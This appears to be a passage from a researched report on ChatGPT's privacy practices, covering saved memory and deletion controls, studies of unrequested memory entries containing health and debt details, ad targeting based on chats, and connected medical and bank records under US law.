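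Deleting a chat does not delete any saved memory, and the newer version of memory gives users more places to clear. OpenAI tells users to remove a detail from the summary, saved memories, chats, stored files and connected apps, and says the changes can take time. The table shows what each control does, according to OpenAI's help page as of October 2026.

| Action | What it does | What it leaves in place |
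|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | Removes the conversation | Any saved memory made from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using the memory; OpenAI may keep a log for up to 30 days | The chat it came from |
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less | The original source |
| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the information in the summary and turns memory off | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use again if the user turns memory back on |
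| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Open a temporary chat | Prevents the chat from creating memories | Existing memories, which the chat may use unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" |

"Don't mention this again" is the easiest of these to misunderstand. A user who chose it for her diagnosis would see the diagnosis mentioned less often and might conclude that ChatGPT had deleted it.

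Users can also keep subjects apart. In *ChatGPT release notes*, a post on a programmer's blog, Willison (2025) welcomed a new option that stops chats in a project from sharing memories with chats outside it. Someone could discuss an illness in one project and work in another, if they set this up beforehand.

### Entries that users did not ask for

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined saved memories in the histories of 80 ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations. About a third of the users were American, and most of the rest were European. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total, or an average of about 32 each.

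Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message containing a term such as "remember", "save" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without an explicit request. OpenAI told users in 2024 that this could happen, but some of its later descriptions suggest otherwise. OpenAI's mid-2026 help page *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember".

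A keyword search will miss some requests, such as "Always answer me in short paragraphs", which is an instruction for the future but contains none of the terms that Dash and colleagues list. Those terms are also in English, though many of their participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Zaman and Hoque searched for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. They examined 7,051 memory logs from 766 of the people whose chats they had studied, and found that no command preceded 95.36% of them. Because the two results are close, the choice of languages probably matters little.

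Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, looked for requests using a language model, GPT-5, instead of keywords and found signs of one in only 0.6% of memories. This analysis also covered 766 users, apparently the same ones, but counted 12,112 memories. The totals probably differ because Zaman and Hoque grouped all the entries from one conversation into a single log.

### What the entries contain

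Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the entries. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing sensitive data, such as health details. Just over half of the participants had at least one sensitive entry, and 35% had one about health.

Under the GDPR, 28% is almost certainly too low, because the law covers any information relating to an identifiable person and OpenAI stores each entry in somebody's account. Even "User likes Nirvana" should count. GPT-4o presumably flagged entries whose wording was obviously personal. Its labels are also rough, matching the researchers' own 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100.

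GPT-4o also found "psychological" information in 52% of entries, but the category includes any preference or goal. Preferences or goals appeared in nearly three-quarters of these entries, and emotions in 14%. One entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure is based on the share of an entry's words that appear anywhere in the user's history, so common words could match by chance. In a separate, more useful check, GPT-4o classified 77% of the entries as stated or closely paraphrased by users, 14% as following logically from what they wrote, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. Others were guesses. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana,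 ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. A similar guess about an illness could distort later advice.

Garimella found that about 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But 23 entries contained medical records, including one that listed six drugs, most with exact doses. Another entry recorded a user's missed mortgage payments, the due dates and the threat of foreclosure, similar to what the woman disclosed in her letter. About 6% identified someone other than the user, such as a child or an ex-partner, who would have no way of finding the entry. Garimella presents these results as a first pass that took a few hours and still needs checking.

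### Whether memory concentrates the most dangerous details

Zaman and Hoque claim that memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits". They compared memory with chats by having Llama apply the same health categories and five-point risk score to both. The table shows their results, and its second row is calculated from their counts.

| Measure | Conversations | Memory logs |
|---|---|---|
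| Llama assigned a health category | 21.31% | 41.11% |
| Llama gave a risk score of 2 or more | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama gave a high or extreme score (4 or 5) | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Age, gender or occupation, as a share of health disclosures | About 40% | 62% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16% | 4% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8% | 5% |

ChatGPT does not appear to favour the most dangerous details when it saves memories. High and extreme scores are as common in memory as in chats, and symptoms and stigmatised conditions make up a smaller share of health disclosures in memory than in chats.

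The figure of 41.11% for health information in memory, twice the rate in chats, is probably too high. Llama gave 81.69% of the memory logs a score of 1 (no personal health data), so at least 1,608 logs received both a health category and a score that contradicts it. Many of them probably recorded only an age or a job. A saved fact such as "User is a teacher" is useful context in a chat about back pain, but reveals nothing about health on its own. The true share is probably nearer 18%, slightly below the rate in chats.

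These doubtful labels also affect the last three rows, because they increase the total number of health disclosures in memory. As a share of all logs, rather than of health disclosures, stigmatised conditions are about as common in memory (1.9%) as in conversations (1.7%), while symptoms are about half as common (1.8% against 3.4%). Named hospitals and doctors are more common in memory (2.7% against 1.8%), and so are clinical identifiers such as record numbers (1.0% against 0.4%). This is the best evidence for Zaman and Hoque's claim, but it is based on 255 logs and on category labels that often contradict Llama's scores.

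A better test would compare each memory with the conversation that produced it, to see which details ChatGPT saved. Zaman and Hoque had the data to link memories to conversations, but they compared only totals.

### Passing remarks and lasting descriptions

Zaman and Hoque make a stronger case that ChatGPT turns passing remarks into lasting descriptions. One of their examples is a memory that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever" and mild breathlessness. The entry would remain even if the cough cleared up within a fortnight. They did not count how often this happens, and they had a model change personal details in the examples to protect users. Readers therefore can't tell how typical the entry is, or whether the user had called the cough persistent.

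When OpenAI announced the new version of dreaming, it acknowledged that saved memories "tend to go stale over time" and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. ChatGPT seems to save lasting facts more often than passing ones, since Dash and colleagues found many more goals and plans than passing emotions in its memories. But even lasting facts can become outdated, and a saved memory that the woman was behind on her mortgage would stay on the list after she had caught up.

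Dreaming might correct the entry if she mentioned paying the arrears. But if it treated the debt as it treats the trip to Singapore, the summary would then record that she had once missed payments. This would be accurate, though she might prefer ChatGPT to forget them.

Memory also gathers scattered facts in one place, so it can expose someone even if no single entry is especially sensitive. An intruder could read a list of 30 facts in a minute or two, while reading hundreds of chats would take days. Garimella had GPT-5 assess 577 users who had at least three memories. It rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk, for example because their entries combined a name with an employer, a job and a city. These ratings are a model's estimates, not the results of attempts to identify the people.

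### Consent to memory and consent to each entry

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and most of its rivals enable memory by default, so many users never chose to switch it on. Leaving it on, like leaving a pre-ticked box ticked, does not show that they agreed to it.

Someone who deliberately turns memory on has agreed to more than someone who doesn't. People often consent to a practice without approving each instance of it, as patients do when a doctor takes notes. OpenAI had disclosed that ChatGPT could pick up details on its own, and users could read and delete what it saved. Asking permission for every entry would be tedious, since most concern matters such as programming projects and bullet points.

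This argument is much weaker for health details, because OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, "like your health details", unless users explicitly asked. Users who accepted memory on those terms had reason to think that ChatGPT would not record their illnesses unasked. They did not consent to health entries that it created without a request, and Dash and colleagues' results suggest that such entries are common.

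OpenAI's current pages give different impressions of how much protection users have. On a help page for its "Your Year with ChatGPT" feature, OpenAI repeats that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless asked. On the main memory page, it warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". Both can be true, since training a model to avoid something does not guarantee that it will.

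OpenAI is more cautious with healthcare organisations. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory is off by default, and the company tells people not to enter patients' protected health information when using it, because its health-privacy contract with the organisation does not cover the feature. Consumers writing about their own illnesses get milder advice, such as to review their settings or use a temporary chat without personalisation.

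General consent also works only if people can notice an entry they dislike. When Zaman and Hoque tried the original version, the "Memory updated" message did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something. Dreaming makes noticing harder because it works in the background. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026), a paper proposing a rival design, goes a little too far in arguing that users cannot audit such a process at all, since they receive its output but cannot inspect how it works. Users can check the summary for mistakes, though not for what it leaves out.

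Zaman and Hoque propose that ChatGPT show a notice with an "undo" button whenever it saves a health detail, and that it offer separate switches for subjects such as health and money. The switches seem more practical because users would set them once, whereas they might soon learn to ignore the notices.

### An audit during the move to dreaming

Both large studies of real users are about saved memories. Zaman and Hoque analysed histories that end in February 2026, four months before the new version of dreaming. They also report that ChatGPT's data exports no longer appear to contain memory entries, so other researchers cannot simply repeat the study.

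Jarin and colleagues used test accounts instead. In June and July 2026 they invented two people, gave them 83 personal details, and disclosed these to ChatGPT and four other services in ordinary-looking chats. In the main test, they did not tell the services to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but left the stored memory. They looked at the memory page, asked each service what it remembered, and asked about each detail separately.

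ChatGPT had kept 67 of the 83 details (81%), including all the financial details and 91% of the health details. No other service had kept as many. Its memory page showed only about 40% of the 83, while its answers to questions about specific details revealed 71%. A user who found no mention of an illness on the page could therefore be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT had not kept it.

The researchers then also deleted the saved memories and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still disclosed the correct detail in 26.7% of its answers to the specific questions. The details it revealed included a bowel disease and drug use. On the same test, Claude disclosed the correct detail in 0.6% of answers and Gemini in none.

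It is unclear which version of memory these results apply to. Jarin and colleagues used free accounts, which OpenAI was due to move to the new version at about that time, and they deleted entries through the "saved memories" controls. Forty-eight hours is also short compared with the 30 days OpenAI allows itself for many deletions, so some details may still have been awaiting removal. That could also explain part of the difference between the memory page and ChatGPT's answers. Repeating the questions after a month, and asking them on a fresh account to measure how often ChatGPT guesses correctly, would show how much it keeps. Even a delay could matter to someone who clears an account before a partner or colleague uses it.

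## Advertising based on chatbot conversations

Since February 2026, OpenAI has used ChatGPT's memories and people's past chats to help choose the advertisements it shows them. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. Both companies say they don't give conversations to advertisers, so the debate is mostly about how the companies themselves use them.

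### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI first showed ads in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free plan or Go, its cheapest paid plan. By 21 October 2026, it offered advertising in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. People on the Plus, Pro, business and education plans see no ads.

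In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, OpenAI asks them for "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant. They cannot simply buy a search term. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation. According to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI's system writes its own queries, which advertisers cannot see, and matches ads to them.

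If several ads fit, OpenAI holds an auction based on both relevance and price, so a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid. The winning advertiser pays roughly the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. The ad appears below ChatGPT's answer with a label. OpenAI says ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers.

OpenAI always uses the current chat and basic details such as general location to choose ads in ChatGPT. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Personalisation was apparently on by default in the US test, since OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) described past chats as part of the normal matching process and told users that they could manage personalisation in their settings.

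Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy, revised in August 2026, relies on consent for personalised ads and on legitimate interests for generic ads, which are based on the current chat, location, time of day and device type. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes the same arrangement, in which European users would see a request to opt in before personalisation begins. Since few people change a default, OpenAI will probably personalise ads for a much smaller share of Europeans than of Americans.

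Users can turn off all ad personalisation or only the use of past chats and memory. Either way, OpenAI still selects ads based on the current chat. Free users can remove ads without paying, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. Temporary chats show no ads.

OpenAI also keeps a list of topics that it uses to make ads more relevant. Users can view and delete this list, and deleting it does not affect their chats. OpenAI does not say on the help page whether deleting a chat removes a topic drawn from it.

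### How Meta uses conversations with its assistant

On 16 December 2025, Meta began using text and voice conversations with Meta AI, along with other information such as likes and follows, to choose which posts and ads people see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

The company gave users no setting to exclude only their conversations with the assistant. They could still adjust the ad topics and posts they saw. WhatsApp conversations were used for advertising only if the user had linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts.

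| | ChatGPT (October–November 2026) | Meta AI (as announced in October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Below ChatGPT's answers, and in a test during image generation | On Facebook, Instagram and other Meta apps |
| What selects an ad | The current chat; with personalisation on, also past chats, memories and reactions to ads | Conversations with Meta AI, along with likes, follows and other activity |
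| What advertisers receive | Totals, such as views and clicks | Reports on how their ads perform |
| Sensitive topics | No ads near chats about personal health, mental health, politics or serious hardship | No use of conversations about health, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or union membership to show ads |
| Who is covered | Free and Go users in 89 countries, except accounts identified as belonging to under-18s | People who use Meta AI, at first excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea |
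| What users can turn off | Personalisation; all ads, by paying more or accepting lower limits | Particular ad topics, but not the use of AI conversations |

### Selling a conversation and using it to target ads

A company sells a conversation when it gives an advertiser a copy in exchange for money. When a company uses a conversation to target ads, it keeps the conversation, uses it to decide who sees an ad, and charges the advertiser for views or clicks. A lender that advertises on ChatGPT therefore gets no copy of the letter to Calderbrook Freight that it could read, pass on or lose in a data breach.

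An advertiser can still infer something about a user who clicks its ad. Suppose a lender writes a hint that its ad is for people who want to combine several debts into one loan. OpenAI lets advertisers add tracking labels to their links, so the lender can tell which ad brought each visitor. If a user clicks the ad and fills in the lender's application form, the lender can guess that the user was discussing their debts with ChatGPT, although OpenAI told it nothing about them. The guess may be wrong, because OpenAI does not treat hints as exact rules.

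Advertisers can also upload lists of customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers to OpenAI and limit a campaign to the people on those lists, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. A bank could use such a list to reach its own borrowers in ChatGPT, regardless of what they had told the chatbot.

PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI required each ad audience list to match at least 25,000 users. This makes it harder to aim an ad at one person. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* reports that the company later removed the minimum for lists of people to exclude. Unless OpenAI checks how many people remain after exclusions, an advertiser might get around the minimum by including 25,000 people and excluding nearly all of them.

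OpenAI can also receive information after a user clicks an ad. Advertisers can install its measurement software on their websites to record purchases and sign-ups, and the software now accepts names, postal codes and scrambled phone numbers to help match buyers to ads. Users who know only that OpenAI keeps their chats private from advertisers may not expect it to learn what they did on an advertiser's site.

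### Which ads the medical-leave letter could attract

When OpenAI launched ads, it kept them away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", but it has since narrowed its rule about health. In April 2026 it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, Search Engine Journal reports. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, excludes ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and from those that reveal personal vulnerability, including housing instability and serious financial hardship. An ad may therefore appear below a general question about hay fever tablets, but not below a chat in which someone reveals a serious diagnosis.

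No ad should appear in the conversation about the letter to Calderbrook Freight, because the woman's illness is the reason for her request. Her missed mortgage payments alone might not have prevented ads, because OpenAI considers whether a subject is central to the conversation, and a "passing reference" does not necessarily rule them out. One sentence about a mortgage in a request for a leave letter could count as a passing reference.

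The rule protects her less in later chats. Suppose a week later she asks ChatGPT to help her plan a household budget and mentions neither her illness nor her arrears. An ad can appear there because nothing in the new chat is sensitive. OpenAI's placement rules cover where an ad may appear, but not which earlier chats may help to select it. Its help page lists past chats and memory among the signals for choosing ads, with no exception for health or debt. OpenAI says it uses only "select signals" from them, so it may leave out sensitive ones, but it does not describe a filter for this.

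A separate set of rules about products affects which ads she might see. OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and debt assistance, but it allows approved US advertisers to promote personal loans and mortgages, case by case. A loan for consolidating debts is usually a personal loan, so an approved lender could probably advertise one to her, while a firm offering to negotiate her debts down could not. OpenAI also bans ads for individual jobs but allows recruitment sites to advertise if their ads don't mention a particular vacancy.

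Meta's exclusion limits which conversations can influence ads, rather than where ads appear. If she had drafted the letter with Meta AI, Meta's promise would have covered her diagnosis but not her arrears or her fear of losing her job, so Meta could have shown her ads for loans or recruitment on Instagram. Meta might instead treat the whole conversation as being about health and not use it for ads, but it did not explain in its announcement how it handles mixed conversations.

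Meta's list closely follows the GDPR's categories of sensitive data, and both leave out debts and most details of employment. A ban on health targeting should stop an ad for a multiple sclerosis drug, but it does much less to stop ads based on the money and job problems that often follow an illness. Lenders and recruiters would most like to know about those problems. OpenAI's rule on serious financial hardship covers some of this gap, but only if the user mentions the hardship in the current chat and OpenAI's systems recognise it.

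### What ads people have been shown

SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking ChatGPT ads, entered 50,006 US prompts into ChatGPT on 23 July 2026, divided about equally among 20 subjects (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). Ads appeared below 25.9% of the answers overall, 15.2% of those about finance and 28.7% of those about healthcare. The healthcare rate was more than ten times the rate in Google's AI Mode.

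SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose, and by July OpenAI allowed ads near general questions about health, so the healthcare figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules. It does show how much advertising the narrower rule allows near health topics, where a user who had read only the launch announcement would have expected none.

Deda also reports that 14.4% of the ads were no closer in meaning to the prompt than an ad picked at random. For example, a question about dating apps produced an ad for a clothing retailer. In healthcare, the mismatch rate was 5%. Someone who saw an ad on another person's screen could therefore often guess the general subject of a health question, but not whether the person was asking about themselves.

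To examine who sees ChatGPT ads, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 accounts that imitated people of different incomes and ethnic groups. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers for their paper, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. Retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of the ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

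Accounts associated with lower median household incomes were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of income was associated with about 2% lower odds of receiving ads, so a $50,000 difference would correspond to odds less than half as high. The researchers could not tell why. The simulated conversations or the advertisers' choices might explain the pattern, so OpenAI may not have used income at all. The researchers found no significant link between race and receiving ads, but warned that they had too few accounts to rule one out.

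The evidence on sensitive chats is weaker. According to *ChatGPT Ads Explained*, *WIRED* asked 500 questions on a free account and saw ads after about 20% of them, but none on some personal or sensitive subjects. *WIRED* seems to have run the test before OpenAI relaxed its rules in April.

These tests, as reported, do not show whether a disclosure in one chat affects ads in another. Researchers could test this by creating pairs of accounts, mentioning a diagnosis or missed mortgage payments from one account in each pair, and then asking the same ordinary questions from both for several weeks. They would need many pairs because the same prompt can produce an ad in one session and none in the next.

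### The case for and against

OpenAI argues that ads pay for wider access. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and serving those who pay little or nothing is expensive. The company also points out that people can turn off personalisation or avoid ads altogether. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures.

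The choice is less attractive for people with little money. Someone who has missed two mortgage payments probably can't afford a more expensive subscription, and the free version without ads offers fewer messages. She can still turn off personalisation for free, which would do the most to keep her letter from influencing later ads.

Critics argue that people reveal things to chatbots that they would not type into a search box, such as what they can afford and what they fear. The histories donated to Zaman and Garimella only partly support this, since a model guessed incomes slightly better from Google searches than from chats. But a search history seldom connects an illness to a job and a mortgage the way the woman's letter does. An advertiser who could use that connection to target her would know when she was most likely to accept an expensive loan.

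Before the test began, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (January 2026) described OpenAI's assurances as vague and easy to reinterpret. The April change supports that criticism, since OpenAI narrowed its health exclusion within about two months. However, the current policy is more specific than the original promise and names financial hardship, which the launch announcement did not.

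The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a language model can reliably recognise a sensitive topic. OpenAI concedes that its review system can make mistakes, but its ad policies do not give an error rate for ad placement, so users cannot tell how often ads appear in conversations that should have none.

Anthropic announced on 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began, that "Claude will remain ad-free". It promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, according to a report on LexisNexis. Anthropic argued that people often share more with an assistant than with a search engine, and that a company that earns money from ads has a reason to steer conversations towards a purchase.

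The statement was also marketing. Anthropic earns most of its money from subscriptions and business customers, so refusing ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic was also running satirical commercials about ads in chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "clearly dishonest", saying OpenAI would not run ads the way they depicted, and added that ChatGPT served far more people for free.

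In May 2026 Anthropic's official position was still that Claude had no ads, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that this will probably change as costs rise, noting that Altman was also once reluctant to run ads. Anthropic's promise covers only advertising, so someone who moves to Claude to keep an illness from influencing ads still has to turn off the training setting to keep the conversation from being used to train future models.

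## Services that ask for medical records or bank accounts

In the cases described so far, users typed or uploaded personal details themselves. In 2026 OpenAI began inviting people to connect ChatGPT to their hospital records and bank accounts. ChatGPT then receives new information from them automatically. OpenAI has changed the terms of the health feature several times since January, and most of the changes loosened the original protections.

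### What a user can connect

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users on 7 January 2026, as it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. The current version is available in the United States on free and paid consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. Users can connect it to Apple Health, Health Connect (the Android equivalent), the patient portals of supported US hospital systems, and two companies, One Medical and Function Health. Data from a fitness tracker can reach ChatGPT through the phone's health app.

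On a phone, users choose which categories to share, such as sleep or exercise. To connect a hospital, they sign in to its patient portal and complete its consent steps. In its first help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI warned that the data could include "anything that's in your record". A woman who wants help with one brain scan might also share a record of an old antidepressant prescription. ChatGPT then asks her to check her conditions, medications and family history, so she may also be sharing information about her relatives' illnesses.

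### From a separate space to every chat

In January, Health was a separate part of ChatGPT with its own chats, files and memories. ChatGPT could use ordinary chats to answer a question in Health, but OpenAI promised that health information would "never flow back" into ordinary chats. If someone raised a health question elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving to Health.

In *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, its announcement of the July version, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside the separate space. It concluded that moving there was "an unnecessary step" and let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat. The figure suggests that people found the separation inconvenient, but OpenAI could also have responded by extending the protections to health conversations elsewhere.

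The July version asked for permission before ChatGPT used the records, and users could allow it once or always. In September, OpenAI made new connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, its term for add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services. The options are "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". The default is "Allow low-risk actions", which presumably includes reading because it comes after "Allow read actions" in the list. ChatGPT may therefore read a new user's records without asking her first, unless she changes the setting.

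| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Only in Health | In any chat | In any chat |
| Permission for each use | Automatic within Health | ChatGPT asks, unless the user chooses "always" | Depends on the plugin setting (changed in September) |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay in Health | Available in other chats | Available in other chats |
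| Training on conversations that use the records | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Possible, unless the user turns training off |
| Use for targeting ads | No use of records, conversations or memories | No use of records or of conversations that use them | No use of records; no specific promise about conversations |

Suppose the woman who wrote to Calderbrook Freight had connected her hospital's portal to ChatGPT. When she asked for a letter about medical leave, ChatGPT could add details from her records that seemed relevant, such as the name of her drug or the date of her scan. She would then have to notice and remove details she had never typed.

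Early users still have their old chats in a project with its own memory. Anyone can recreate some of the original separation by setting up such a project.

### Training, advertising and access by other people

According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, the company does not train its models on the records it receives. If the user's training setting allows it, OpenAI may train on conversations that refer to the records and on "content derived from" them. If the woman asks what her scan means, OpenAI may therefore train on her question and ChatGPT's explanation, but not on the hospital's report.

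In July OpenAI had ruled this out "regardless of the model-training setting". The promise was still on a version of the help page that OpenAI published after the September change. Someone who connected a hospital that autumn could have read it and left training on, relying on the exception for health. OpenAI does not say in the November notice whether the new rule also covers conversations held under the old promise.

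OpenAI's promise about advertising has narrowed in the same way. The company still says it does not use the connected records to target ads, but it no longer says this about conversations that use those records. These conversations have therefore lost a specific protection, and OpenAI's general rules allow past chats to help select ads when personalisation is on. The change does not show that OpenAI has begun using these conversations for ads.

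OpenAI lets vendors access health information when they provide hosting, customer support, or "safety monitoring and improvement services" on its instructions. It does not name the vendors in the notice or exempt health conversations from human review. In January it named one partner, b.well, which connected ChatGPT to hospitals' records.

Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026 over outside access to chats in general. They allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. That number could include many conversations without sensitive details, such as those about recipes or homework.

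### What disconnecting removes

A user can disconnect a hospital or health app at any time, and within 30 days OpenAI deletes the data it received from that source. Anything from the records that appeared in a chat remains until the user deletes the chat. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from the records, but it can create memories from conversations about the records, and the user has to delete those memories separately.

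Disconnecting therefore removes the most complete copy of the records but may leave the most revealing details in the chat history. If ChatGPT had explained that a scan was consistent with multiple sclerosis, that explanation would still be in the woman's history after the scan report was removed.

### Why HIPAA does not follow the record

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, covers only certain organisations, though many Americans think of HIPAA as a general law on medical privacy. The rule applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, companies that process health transactions for them, and contractors that handle patients' data on their behalf. These contractors must sign a business associate agreement, which sets out how they may use the data and requires them to protect it.

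The woman's hospital must follow HIPAA when it stores her scan. She has a right to a copy and can have it sent to an app of her choice. If she sends it to ChatGPT, OpenAI is serving her rather than working as the hospital's contractor, so HIPAA does not protect OpenAI's copy, though it still protects the identical original at the hospital.

OpenAI acknowledged in its first help page that HIPAA "does not apply to consumer health products like ChatGPT Health". It does offer business associate agreements for ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and insurers. If a doctor entered the scan into that product under such an agreement, HIPAA would apply to the copy on OpenAI's systems.

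Under HIPAA, hospitals can share records for treatment and billing without asking the patient each time. But a hospital generally needs a patient's written authorisation before it gives her diagnosis to her employer or uses it for another company's marketing, and it can't remove that requirement by changing its own policies.

### The protections that remain

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with Facebook and others for advertising after promising to keep it private. An FTC rule also requires companies that offer personal health records not covered by HIPAA to notify people of breaches. This rule probably applies to Health in ChatGPT, which gathers records from several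 sources for the user.

A rule against breaking promises gives users little protection if the company can change the promise. OpenAI was free in November to offer weaker terms for future conversations. Training on earlier conversations would be less clearly legal, because the FTC has long treated applying new, weaker terms to old data as potentially unfair or deceptive unless customers agree.

Washington and Nevada have laws written specifically for health data outside HIPAA, and OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some information in Health may count as "consumer health data" under them. Both laws require consent for uses beyond the service a person requested and give people a right to have their data deleted. Washington also lets individuals sue. Its law defines consumer health data by what the information reveals about someone's health, so it should also cover a diagnosis typed into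 an ordinary chat. Most other states have no comparable law.

Users could also try to enforce OpenAI's terms themselves, but the company may use the same terms as a defence. In a privacy case over ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff's claims were "barred because she consented" to its terms and privacy policy, which state that it may disclose users' prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

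### Linked bank accounts and credit reports

On 15 May 2026 OpenAI introduced a similar feature for users' finances, described in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*. At first, only US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use it. OpenAI added Plus subscribers in June and began extending the feature to Free and Go users on 2 October, according to its release notes.

Users connect their accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then access balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It cannot move money, pay bills or make trades. Users can separately connect an Experian credit report, which includes their payment history. They enter their identity details in Experian's form, and OpenAI receives the report.

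The woman's missed mortgage payments could therefore reach ChatGPT even if she never mentioned them. Her transactions might also show a payment to a neurology clinic, from which a model could infer an illness. OpenAI's promises about connected medical records would not cover that inference, because it would be based on her bank data.

OpenAI makes fewer promises about financial data than about medical records. It says in *Finances in ChatGPT* that conversations follow the user's general training setting, but it does not separately exclude the account data from training or advertising. This omission has mattered more since October, when access expanded to Free and Go users, the ones who see ads. OpenAI also says it plans to let people apply for recommended credit cards within ChatGPT, with help from the financial software company Intuit, which would make a person's balances useful for selling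 to them as well as advising them.

| | Medical records in Health | Accounts in Finances | The same facts typed or uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ChatGPT receives | The connected records, with updates | Balances, transactions, investments and debts, with updates; a credit report if connected | What the user enters |
| Training on the source material | No | No separate promise | Possible for uploaded files, unless the user opts out |
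| Training on the conversation | Possible, unless the user opts out | Possible, unless the user opts out | Possible, unless the user opts out |
| How to remove it | Disconnect, then delete chats and memories | Disconnect, then delete chats and financial memories | Delete chats, memories and saved files |
| Main US legal protection | Consumer protection law; health-data laws in some states | Consumer protection law; financial privacy law may also apply | Consumer protection law; health-data laws in some states for health details |

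The law is also less clear for financial data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main US law on financial privacy, covers "financial institutions", a term that includes many companies that are not banks. OpenAI does not say on its help page whether it counts as one when it offers Finances. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that would let apps use bank data only for the service a customer had requested. It began reconsidering the rule in 2025, before companies had to comply.

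If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI and Plaid delete the data from that connection within 30 days, though Plaid may keep some information where the law permits or requires it. As with Health, disconnecting does not remove what ChatGPT has already said about the account in a chat.

### The same facts in an ordinary chat

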